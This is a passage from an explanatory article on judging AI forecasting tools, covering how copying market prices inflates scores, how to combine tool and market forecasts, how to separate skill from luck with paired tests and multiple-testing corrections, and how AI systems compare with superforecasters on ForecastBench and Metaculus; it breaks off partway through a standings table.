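The price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the model's forecasts were less accurate than the price it was given. The best AI system in ForecastBench's original results also did worse than the price in its prompt, scoring 0.109 on these questions. With search, the AIA Forecaster improved on the price, although this was a backtest with only 76 questions.

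Some tests reward copying even more directly. In August 2025 the Bridgewater team also ran its system on 1,750 open markets and scored each forecast by its squared distance from the market price. A tool that could see the price could have scored a perfect 0 by copying it. The team had blocked the system's access to the main prediction markets, so the test was a reasonable way to compare versions of the system.

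### The score a pure copier would get

On ForecastBench, a forecaster who submitted the freeze value every time would have had a Brier Index of 70.93 in August 2026. *The copier line* calculates this as follows:

1. The crowd forecast on the day forecasts were due had a mean Brier score of 0.0769 across all resolved market questions.
2. The freeze value is older and therefore less accurate. On the 3,175 questions for which both are known, its Brier score was 0.0076 worse.
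3. Adding the two gives 0.0845, which converts to an index of 70.93.

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than this. A tool that looked up the latest price just before the deadline could have reached about 72.3, matching or beating 239 of them. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and the system from Cassi AI scored 76.6, but both had seen the freeze values. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

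This analysis was published under the pseudonym Dominus, so readers can't judge it by its author's reputation. But the code and forecasts are public, so readers can check it, and they can reproduce the 70.93 with only a calculator and ForecastBench's published figures.

Dominus also tested whether each of 527 entries differed from the market by more than chance would explain. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. These tests used the price on the due date, although the post describes it as the price that forecasters "were shown". The prompts contained a price from ten days earlier, so some of the 442 entries may have matched or beaten that price.

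Two entries beat the market in tests without the correction. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median was 0.0173 better (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. The argument is good in the superforecasters' case, because ForecastBench's designers recruited them as a comparison group before there were any results. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

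### Why the margin over the market doesn't reveal copying

An obvious remedy is to rank tools by how far they beat the market. If several tools answer the same N questions, a tool's mean margin is

(1/N) Σ [(m − y)² − (p − y)²] = market's Brier score − tool's Brier score,

where m is the market price, p is the tool's forecast and y is the outcome. The market's Brier score is the same for every tool, so subtracting each tool's score from it gives the same ranking as the Brier scores themselves. A copier that ranked first before will still rank first.

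*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, shows how ranking models by their "edge over the market" can mislead. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the market price scored 0.069 and beat all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The combination that came closest, a version of GPT-4o, had the price in its prompt, as did 14 of the top 15. The ranking would have rewarded models for losing the least accuracy relative to a price they had been given.

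The margin is still useful for a single tool, since it shows whether a buyer would have done better to read the price herself. But she has to compare forecasts and prices from the same moment, because a tool that only looked up today's price would beat the ten-day-old price by 0.0076 on average.

### Combining the tool with the market

Suppose all 300 of the invented tool's questions had a market price when the tool answered, and the prices scored 0.085. The tool's 0.09 is slightly worse, but a less accurate forecaster can still add information if its mistakes differ from the market's.

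She can test this by averaging the tool's forecast with the price on every question. Call the tool's Brier score T, the market's M, and the mean product of their errors C. The average of the two forecasts has a Brier score of

(T + M + 2C)/4.

On a yes/no question, both errors have the same sign, so their product is never negative. It is small when one forecast is close to the outcome and the other is far away. For example, if the market gives 40% to an event that happens and the tool gives it 80%, the errors are 0.6 and 0.2, and their product is 0.12.

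If the tool copies the market and makes every error about 3% larger, C is 0.0875 and the average scores about 0.087, which is worse than the price alone. If C is 0.060, the average scores

(0.09 + 0.085 + 0.12)/4 = 0.074.

The second tool is well worth having, although its own score is no better than the copier's.

The buyer can use a shortcut, because the score of the average also equals the mean of the two scores minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between the forecasts. In this example, the average beats the market only if the typical gap (the square root of that mean squared gap) is more than 10 percentage points. For C to be 0.060, the typical gap has to be 23 points. A tool that stays within two or three points of the price can improve the average only very slightly, whatever the outcomes.

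A simple average gives both forecasts a weight of one half. The weight on the tool that gives the best score is

w = (M − C)/(T + M − 2C),

which is 45% when C is 0.060. The weight looks like a direct measure of what the tool contributes. On 1,610 questions from a large prediction market, the *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, but a combination with a weight of 0.33 on the tool scored 0.106. On the 76 ForecastBench questions the tool's weight was 0.87. That weight can't all be credited to the tool's own research, because the version tested there, which scored 0.075, had already seen the price.

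The improvement from 0.111 to 0.106 is some of the best evidence that an AI that trails the market can still add to it. But it comes from a backtest, and leakage is a particular danger here because leaked news is information that the old price lacked. The 1,610 questions also cover only 322 markets, because the team asked about each market on five dates.

Weights are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the 0.87 weight ran from 0.42 to 1. When a tool stays close to the price, the top and bottom of the fraction are both near zero, so a few surprising outcomes can move the weight from one extreme to the other. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* tested a similar weight by splitting each round's questions into random halves and ranking the models within each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

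### The gain from adding the tool to the price

The preprint prefers to measure how much the tool improves a forecast that already uses the price:

1. Fit a formula that predicts the outcomes from the market price alone, and calculate its mean log score.
2. Fit a second formula that uses both the price and the tool's forecast, and calculate its mean log score.
3. Subtract the first score from the second.
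4. Subtract a further 1/(2N), where N is the number of questions. Adding any second input, even random numbers, improves the fit to past data by about this much on average.

The result is in nats, the unit of a log score that uses natural logarithms. A gain of 0.09 nats means the tool raises the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 9% on a typical question. Unlike the weight, the gain doesn't depend on how the formula divides credit between two similar forecasts. If the forecasts are nearly the same, the second formula fits barely better than the first, whichever forecast gets the weight.

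Vaticinus applied this method to 370,972 forecasts from ForecastBench's own runs of leading models between July 2024 and May 2026. The average gain was about 0.001 nats, and newer models did no better than older ones. For 23 superforecasters in the July 2024 round, the average gain was about 0.09 nats. Step 4 removed about three-quarters of the models' apparent gain but only a sixth of the superforecasters'.

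These results come with several limits:

- The human figure comes from one round. When Vaticinus scored both groups on the same 56 questions, the 95% interval for the gap between them ran from 0.004 to 0.177 nats, so the real gap could be very small.
- The preprint gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on those questions, while *The copier line* gives 0.1003 on nearly the same set. The preprint may have used the older freeze values. If so, part of what the superforecasters "added" was ten days of news.
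- Most of the models had simple prompts. Systems with search and other tools, which outside teams had entered, averaged 0.004 nats, but this fell to almost nothing without their best round.
- The questions all had a market price to begin with. Models might add more where there is little trading, or none.
- Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The measure is also too noisy to rank individual models. Rankings from random halves of the questions had a correlation of only 0.09, possibly in part because the models hardly differ in what they add. The low correlation is still a reason for caution when using the measure on one tool with 300 questions. For such a tool, the correction in step 4 would be 0.0017 nats, which is more than the average model's gain.

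The two studies don't really conflict, because the AIA Forecaster did a lot of its own research, while most of ForecastBench's models answered from a prompt alone. Vaticinus hypothesizes that doing research adds information but using a larger model doesn't.

### Trading profit

A tool can forecast as accurately as the market and still lose money. This limits profit as a test, although using profit does seem to avoid these statistical problems, because a tool that only copies the market price gives no reason to bet.

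Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, describe the test behind the ProphetArena leaderboard. They gave models the latest news and prices for 1,367 events on Kalshi, about three-quarters of them in sports. They then simulated a $1 bet in every market on whichever side the model considered better value. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5's bets returned 94 cents per dollar. The other four models highlighted in the paper returned between 81 and 91 cents, so the abstract's description of the returns as "promising" is too favorable.

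Trading costs can greatly reduce returns under this betting rule. If a contract is worth 2 cents but sells for 3, a $1 stake will return 67 cents on average. The one-cent difference would barely affect a Brier score.

The size of the bets matters as well, and so does which side of the market price a forecast falls on. Yang and colleagues imagine an event with a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. A forecaster who says 45% has a better expected Brier score than one who says 90% (0.2625 against 0.33), but she buys "no" and loses 10 cents per contract on average. The forecaster who says 90% buys "yes" and gains 10 cents on average, because his forecast is on the right side of the price even though it is further from the true probability.

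His profit depends on keeping the bets small. Suppose both forecasters instead stake all their money every time, splitting it between "yes" and "no" according to their own probabilities. Yang and colleagues show that this is the best rule for maximising the expected logarithm of one's wealth. The second forecaster's money grows by 80% if the event happens and shrinks by 80% if it doesn't. Over many bets he would typically lose about 25% per bet, compared with 2.5% for the first forecaster.

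Under this rule, each bet multiplies the forecaster's money by p/m, where p is the probability she gave to what happened and m is its market price. The logarithm of p/m is her log score minus the market's. So before costs, profit measures her margin over the market, and it ranks forecasters who bet on the same questions in the same order as their log scores. Under other staking rules, profit also depends on how boldly they bet.

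Real profits are also harder to interpret because winners are more likely than losers to report their results. The founder who told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi had multiplied his money about 57,000 times. If every price were fair, no betting strategy would have a better than 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, so luck could explain it only if a very large number of people had tried something similar. The result is therefore decent evidence of an edge, provided that the founder's figures are right and include all his accounts.

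It is less clear what kind of edge the AI has. Alexander points out that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to find and study one mispriced contract. A trader that fast can profit from mispriced contracts that others overlook without being a better judge of the questions people care about. The founder said he could not multiply his money by as much again, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar AIs were arriving. A buyer who wants to use profit as evidence should ask for the results, stakes and fees of every account, including those that lost money.

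### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and human superforecasters. Good Judgment, which competes with such systems, summarised the results. The newspaper backtested the AI on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls against leakage, and the AI did about as well as the market.

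A possible reason is that the AI used market forecasts. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from futures prices, as starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet judge where the market was wrong.

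According to Good Judgment, superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times analysis that found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024–2025. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time.

That example is weaker evidence than it seems. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' certainty improved their Brier score by only 0.0064, but would have given them the worst possible score if the Fed had held rates. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the whole comparison with the AI covers little more than a dozen decisions, many of which were probably easy to predict.

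Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist the market's overreactions to news. This is true of a tool that always follows the price, but developers can build one that doesn't. The Bridgewater team blocked prediction-market sites, and its system still beat the price on the 76 ForecastBench questions, by 0.085 to 0.096.

### When using the price is good practice

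Someone who wants the best available probability of a rate cut should want her tool to read the futures price. The AIA Forecaster's score improved from 0.085 to 0.075 when it had access to the price, and a user who acts on the forecast benefits wherever the information came from. Vaticinus criticizes leaderboards but supports the plain Brier score as the right measure for such a user.

The objection to copying market prices is that it limits what the track record proves. A user who asks about questions with active markets can rely on the tool's score, but she should compare it with the market price's own score, since she can get the price for free. The tool may still save her time by finding the right market and reading its rules. If most of her questions have no market, as with a company's own product launch or a dispute with a supplier, a score earned with the help of prices is weak evidence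 of how well the tool will do for her. Bridgewater's researchers give the same warning about areas where no prices exist.

The better the tool does its own research, the less accuracy it would lose without market prices. ForecastBench's simply prompted models fell almost to the level of guessing, while the AIA Forecaster, with search, lost only 0.010. The buyer can ask the maker to run the tool on new questions with prediction markets blocked, and to record the market price at the same moment for comparison. The block won't be perfect, because news articles quote betting odds and the tool may find bookmakers' prices, poll averages or other people's published forecasts. If the invented tool scores 0.09 with prices and 0.15 on similar questions without them, 0.15 is the better guide for a buyer whose questions have no market.

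## Telling skill from luck

A tool that does its own research on fairly chosen questions can still owe its score to luck. Suppose, as before, that the invented tool scores 0.09 and the market price scores 0.085 on the same 300 questions, so the tool trails by 0.005. Before a buyer concludes that the market forecasts better, she needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

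Scores on single questions vary widely. A tool that always answers 10% or 90%, and is on the right side nine times in ten, scores 0.01 on those questions and 0.81 on the rest. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.24, so their mean over 300 questions has a standard error of 0.24/√300, or 0.014, which is roughly how far luck moves it. If the market's scores varied as much and came from 300 different questions, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of 0.020, four times the gap the buyer wants to measure.

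She can do much better by pairing the scores. On each question she subtracts the market's score from the tool's, and then she works only with the 300 differences. An upset that costs the tool 0.81 usually costs the market nearly as much, so most of the variation cancels. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard error of their mean is

0.08 / √300 = 0.0046.

The gap of 0.005 is only 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good forecasters would end up at least this far apart about 28% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the tool's score runs from 0.014 worse than the market's to 0.004 better. The buyer therefore can't conclude either that the market is better or that the two are equally good.

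To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.005 at the usual 5% significance level, she would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.08² / 0.005² ≈ 2,000 questions.

The 1.96 sets the significance level, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Halving the gap to be detected would quadruple the number of questions needed. Metaculus pairs scores in the same way. Its 99 shared questions in spring 2026 gave a 95% interval from 4.87 points in the Pros' favour to 2.37 points in the bots' favour. With that much variation, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions to reliably detect a gap as small as the 1.25 points it observed.

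### When one event settles many questions

These calculations treat every question as a separate test. But suppose 50 of the 300 questions, about tariffs, cabinet posts and court appointments, all depend on who wins one election. If the tool gave the eventual winner a better chance than the market did, it will probably beat the market on most of the 50. The calculations would treat those wins as separate successes, even though they all came from one good or lucky call about the election.

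If the questions fall into groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 questions are worth 81. The standard error rises from 0.0046 to 0.0089, and the gap of 0.005 shrinks to about half a standard error. In the extreme case, all the questions are copies of one another. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, use this case to prove that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster for every possible set of events, however many questions it asks.

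The buyer rarely knows the correlation, but she can get a standard error without it by resampling whole groups:

1. Put all questions that depend on the same event into one group.
2. Draw groups at random until there are as many as in the original record. The same group can come up more than once, and each draw brings all of the group's questions with it.
3. Calculate the mean difference between the tool and the market in this artificial record.
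4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Drawing single questions instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. The *AIA Forecaster*'s 1,610 questions, for example, are naturally grouped by market, since several questions came from each one.

Sometimes the links between questions are too vague to assign each question to one event. A recession, for example, affects employment, elections and share prices. The buyer can then group questions by month or quarter, although a long crisis will still link neighbouring periods. Resampling also needs a fair number of groups. It is unreliable with five, and it can't work if one election settles every question, because there is only one group.

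### The best of many entries

Now suppose the maker had 20 versions of its tool, each truly 0.005 worse than the market, and tested each on 300 questions. If luck affects the versions independently, the best of the 20 will on average score 1.87 standard errors, or 0.0086, better than their true average, so it will appear to beat the market by 0.0036.

| Versions tested | Best version's expected lead over the average | Apparent margin over the market |
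|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.0050 |
| 5 | 0.0054 | +0.0004 |
| 20 | 0.0086 | +0.0036 |
| 100 | 0.0116 | +0.0066 |

Real versions of one tool make many of the same mistakes, so luck creates smaller gaps between their scores. If their score differences had a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 would lead by half as much, 0.0043.

The same thing happens on public leaderboards. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed for a report in February 2026. Several expected an AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench fairly soon but doubted that it would mean much. Developers test several systems every two weeks, and one respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

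The complaint is right that repeated attempts can explain a narrow win, but they can't explain how AI systems got close to the mark. A system that is truly 0.005 worse than its rival has a 14% chance of coming out ahead over 300 independent questions, and among 20 such systems at least one almost certainly will. For a system that is 0.02 worse, the chance is about 1 in 130,000.

A buyer who knows about all the attempts can correct for them. The correction usually starts with each version's p-value, the chance of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the version were no better than the market. Accepting every version with a p-value below 5% is too lenient, because 20 independent versions that only equal the market would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false win. If the 527 ForecastBench entries in *The copier line* all only equaled the market, that rule would produce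 about 26 false wins.

The strictest remedy divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of 20 versions needs a p-value below 0.25%. A false-discovery correction is more lenient and is designed to keep false wins to at most 5%, on average, of the wins it accepts. The most common one, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. It accepts every version down to the last one that meets its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.2% and 3%, and no later one meets its threshold, the first two versions pass, whereas all four would have counted as wins without the correction.

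The correction identifies which leads are believable, but it doesn't adjust for how much luck has inflated them. To estimate their true size, the buyer can look at how widely the versions' scores are spread. If the 20 mean scores have a standard deviation of 0.0046, equal to the standard error, luck alone would explain the spread, and she should expect the leader to fall back to the average. If the standard deviation is 0.0065, the variance is twice what luck alone would produce, so about half of it reflects real differences, and she should expect the leader to keep about half its lead. Neither method works if the maker tested 100 versions but disclosed only 20.

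### Contests that reward gambling

When only first place counts, forecasters have a reason to gamble. Suppose every question in a contest depends on the same toss-up election. An honest forecaster answers 50% throughout and is certain to score 0.25. A gambler picks one party to win and answers every question 0% or 100% to match. She scores either 0 or 1, so her average is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest score, but she finishes first half the time. A company that enters two bots, one betting on each party, is certain to have the winning bot.

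Milder bets can also put a forecaster ahead. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that decides whether a series of other coins will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster gives heads 50% on every toss and expects a log score of −0.69 per toss. One who bets that the hidden toss favoured heads gives heads two-thirds every time, and expects −0.64 if she is right and −0.87 if she is wrong. Her average is worse, at −0.75, but over a long series a correct guess will almost certainly put her ahead of the honest forecaster. It is unclear whether language models use such strategies, but a bias can have the same effect without any intent. If an organiser compares many models with different biases, the model whose bias happened to suit that year's questions will rank first.

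Even when a contest has only one question, a forecaster can improve her chance of winning by exaggerating her forecast. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

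In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen measured the incentive to distort forecasts by simulating a contest with five numeric questions. One entrant knew the exact distribution from which the simulation would draw each answer, and about 30 others had to guess. When she reported truthfully, she finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 10% expected by chance. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Luck slightly inflates the last two figures, because each is the best result from the many distortions the researchers tried.

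Results were more discouraging for yes/no questions, where skilled forecasters who reported honestly were the least likely to reach the top five. In 10,000 simulated contests of ten questions each, skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain forecast to 0% or 100% at random reached the top five most often, followed by unskilled forecasters. The skilled group's forecasts were all close to the truth and therefore to one another, while the unskilled group's varied enough for some forecasters to get lucky. Extending the five-question design to about ten questions made the gain from distorting one forecast much smaller.

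People do play this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". He estimated his chances by weighing how likely his predictions were to be right against how many competitors had made similar ones. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results, run by the data-science platform Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

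### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty the single best strategy. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can change her probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts, so some changes make no difference to who wins. Their solution is to award the prize by lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

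1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. Say three forecasters give an event 90%, 70% and 40%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.99, 0.91 and 0.64, and their chances of winning the prize are 40.5%, 36.5% and 23%. If there are several questions, the organiser averages each person's chances over all of them.

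The forecaster can't change the other scores in the formula, so she can improve her chance of winning only by improving her own expected score. The Brier score is proper, so she does this by reporting what she believes. This holds even if one election settles every question.

The drawback is that the best forecaster often doesn't win. In a contest with n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster facing 99 others would win at most 2% of the time. If the invented tool and the market were the only entrants, with true scores of 0.09 and 0.085, the market would win only 50.25% of the time.

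A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But if the market's lead of 0.005 is real, the lotteries would need about 47,000 independent questions to rank the market first 86% of the time, while comparing mean scores would need only 300. This version also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe that the questions are unrelated, which rules out the election example.

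An organiser could award the money by lottery and still publish everyone's mean scores, which are much better evidence of skill. But the published ranking then becomes a prize too. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a lottery won't remove the temptation to gamble if the reputation from ranking first is worth more than the prize money, and they suggest keeping winners anonymous. An AI company enters a public leaderboard largely for the reputation, so it would gain little from an anonymous win. A long contest on varied questions is the more realistic remedy for such companies.

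### Checking a record while it grows

A maker can also get lucky by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose it compares its tool with the market every month and issues a press release as soon as the difference is significant. The 5% error rate of an ordinary test assumes a single look at a sample whose size was chosen in advance, and each extra look adds another chance of a false positive. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) reports a simulation in which common tests with a nominal error rate of 5% gave false positives up to 15% of the time when the tester could stop early. It also notes that researchers often do something similar without realizing it, by trying a method on part of the data and continuing only if the results look promising.

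They propose a test that works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the market is at least as good as the tool on every question. Suppose the market gives an event 60% and the tool gives it 80%. If the true probability were 70%, the two forecasts would have the same expected Brier score, so the evaluator sets odds that are fair at 70%. If she stakes half her money, her total grows by 21% when the event happens and halves when it doesn't. She carries the total over to the next question, and decides how much to stake on each question before she knows the outcome.

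If the market is at least as good on every question, these bets are fair or worse, and her chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can check her balance after every question and stop whenever she likes. If it reaches $20, she can reject the claim at the 5% level. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) applies the same idea to calibration.

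Rejecting that claim shows only that the tool was better some of the time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than her rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. With enough data, a powerful test of this kind would reject the claim that the rival is always at least as good, even though the rival is better overall. The paper instead constructs a confidence interval for the average difference up to each point in time. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true average difference, however often the evaluator checks.

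One study compared the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. By the end, the betting odds had the better Brier score, with an interval of 0.0006 to 0.0027 for the difference. A difference that small became clear only after about 10,000 games.

Being able to check the results at any time makes the intervals wider. For the invented tool, if the score differences follow a bell curve, the simplest of Choe and Ramdas's formulas gives a margin of at least 0.014 either way after 300 questions, compared with 0.009 for an ordinary interval. The basic methods also assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast is made, which isn't the case when questions stay open for months and overlap. Choe and Ramdas say it is still difficult to build powerful tests for forecasts made further ahead.

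### A second, separate period

The strongest check is to choose one version of the tool, leave it unchanged, and score it on new questions from a later period. This guards against several kinds of luck. In the example with 20 versions, the winner appeared to beat the market by 0.0036, but in a second period it would trail by its true 0.005 on average. The buyer doesn't need to know how many versions the maker tried, because only one enters the second test. The gambler who won by betting on an election would have to guess another one correctly to top the table again, and her chance of topping it both times is one in four. The superforecasters' record is persuasive because, as a group, they stayed at the top in their second season.

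Paleka and colleagues stress that the second period needs a new forecast date as well as new outcome dates. Suppose a tool makes all its forecasts in September 2024, half about the first six months of 2025 and half about the rest of the year. A correct bet on the November 2024 election would help it in both halves. If it instead made the second set of forecasts after the election, that bet couldn't help it again.

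The maker should announce the version, the rival and the number of questions before the period begins. It shouldn't add the old questions to the new ones to get a larger sample, because it chose the version for its good luck on the old ones. Another 300 questions would give the same standard error of 0.0046, or a larger one if the questions are related, so they couldn't show whether a gap of 0.005 was skill or luck. They could show that a large lead was mostly luck. If the maker had advertised a lead of 0.02 over the market and the second period showed a deficit of 0.005, the buyer should believe the second figure.

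## How AI forecasters compare with expert humans

In live tests during 2026, the best AI forecasters scored about as well as panels of expert humans, but no test had enough shared questions to show which was better. Headlines about these results often conflate three comparisons: one AI tool against one person, a team of tools against a team of people, and either against the market.

A group's average forecast can be much more accurate than its members' individual forecasts. Suppose ten experts each have a Brier score of 0.10, and their forecasts typically lie 14 percentage points from the group's average. The average forecast then scores 0.08, because averaging lowers the score by the mean squared distance between the forecasts and their average (0.14² is about 0.02). A hypothetical tool that scored 0.09 would beat each expert but not their average forecast.

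### One AI system against a panel of superforecasters

ForecastBench compares single AI systems with the median forecast of its 2024 superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had "likely reached parity". The best system came from Cassi AI, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. The superforecasters still topped the overall table.

In one-sided tests of whether the superforecasters did better, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for DeepMind's system. If DeepMind's system were as good as the superforecasters, it would still fall at least this far behind about one time in seven. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the system is worse, but the test provides little evidence that it is equally good.

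In October, Harford reported that the best specialised AI forecasters scored 68.8 on the benchmark's index and superforecasters scored 68.9. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61. The 68.9 is the score for the superforecaster panel's median forecast, though Harford attributes it to the typical superforecaster. A panel's median is usually harder to beat than a typical member. Cassi's system is also somewhat like a panel. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

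The AI systems did best on dataset questions, where they had caught up with the superforecasters in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for these questions. Until shortly before, only one entry, from Google DeepMind, had done so. One company, Torchcast, made the top three submissions, so the 17 were not all independent successes.

An entry joins the preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission, so the early rankings are based on forecasts made only days ahead. The Institute's own checks suggest that these rankings are fairly stable, and it expected many of the 17 to still rank above the superforecasters on dataset questions when they reached the main leaderboard.

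Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, which more often need judgment about one-off events. The human score in that comparison is based on 57 resolved questions.

### Ten bots against ten Pros

FutureEval compares teams. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros don't answer, so a bot can't get into the team through good luck on the questions that count. For yes/no questions, it then takes the median forecast of the ten bots and the median of the ten Pros, and calculates

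head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

using the probabilities each team gave to what happened. If the bots gave an event 60%, the Pros gave it 66%, and it happened, the bots score −9.5. An average of −20 means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

Metaculus' Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores for all six seasons with a Pro team:

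| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is worked out from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson gives for the summer result.

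The bots did not improve steadily over the first four seasons, and they scored worst in the fourth. The rise to −1.25 in spring 2026 is about four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. Easier questions could explain part of the rise, because the score shrinks towards zero when both teams are nearly certain of the same answer. The further change in summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

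These scores are for the best bots, and adding the rest makes the combined forecast much worse. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots from the summer season, their forecast scored −12.08 against the Pros, about as far behind as the ten best bots had been in 2024. In the spring season, the top bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams again did worse. Most of the additional bots were weaker, and many of them probably shared the same models and news sources, so their errors didn't cancel. A buyer can't assume that an AI forecaster is as good as an expert just because the ten best of 274 are.

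### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A significance test checks whether the data rule out equal skill, and data from a few questions rule out very little. Suppose the invented tool's maker runs it beside an expert panel on 30 questions, and the tool's Brier score is 0.02 worse. If the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, as in the earlier comparison with the market, the standard error is 0.015. The gap is only 1.4 standard errors, so the maker can advertise the tool as "statistically indistinguishable from experts". Yet 0.02 is more than the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench. On 300 questions, the same gap would be more than four standard errors, so the maker could claim parity just by asking fewer questions.

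The p-value of 0.935 for FutureEval's summer season means that if the bots and the Pros were equal, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equal. The summer interval is more informative than the p-value. It includes a Pro lead of more than six points, which the spring interval excludes, so the summer score is weaker evidence of equality than the spring score, even though it is closer to zero.

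To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, an evaluator has to choose the largest gap that wouldn't matter and check that the whole interval falls inside it. If she had set the limit at five points before seeing the results, the bots would have narrowly passed in spring and failed in summer. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an average of about −1.0 and an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. If that is right, the Pros' remaining lead is at most about 4% in the probability given to the actual outcome. The combined result is decent evidence that the best bots are close to the Pros on such questions, and much better evidence than either p-value.

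In spring, the Pros and the bots had nearly the same average score, but the Pros scored better on 64% of the 99 shared questions. The bots' wins were often larger, which kept the averages close. If each team had been equally likely to win any given question, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the Pros were probably more likely to be closer to the truth on a given question. That could matter to someone who needs one forecast for one decision.

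### Single bots against single people

The Pros did better when Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the shared questions. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Metaculus warns that luck can easily move a forecaster up or down such a ranking. Luck should help the bots more, since there were 274 of them and only ten Pros, yet Pros still held the first four places.

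AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Alexander concluded that humans and AIs were in "a statistical dead heat", but about fifty questions are too few to establish either a tie or a winner.

In de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the summer Cup's standings on 20 August, with the season still under way, were:

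| Place | Forecaster | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
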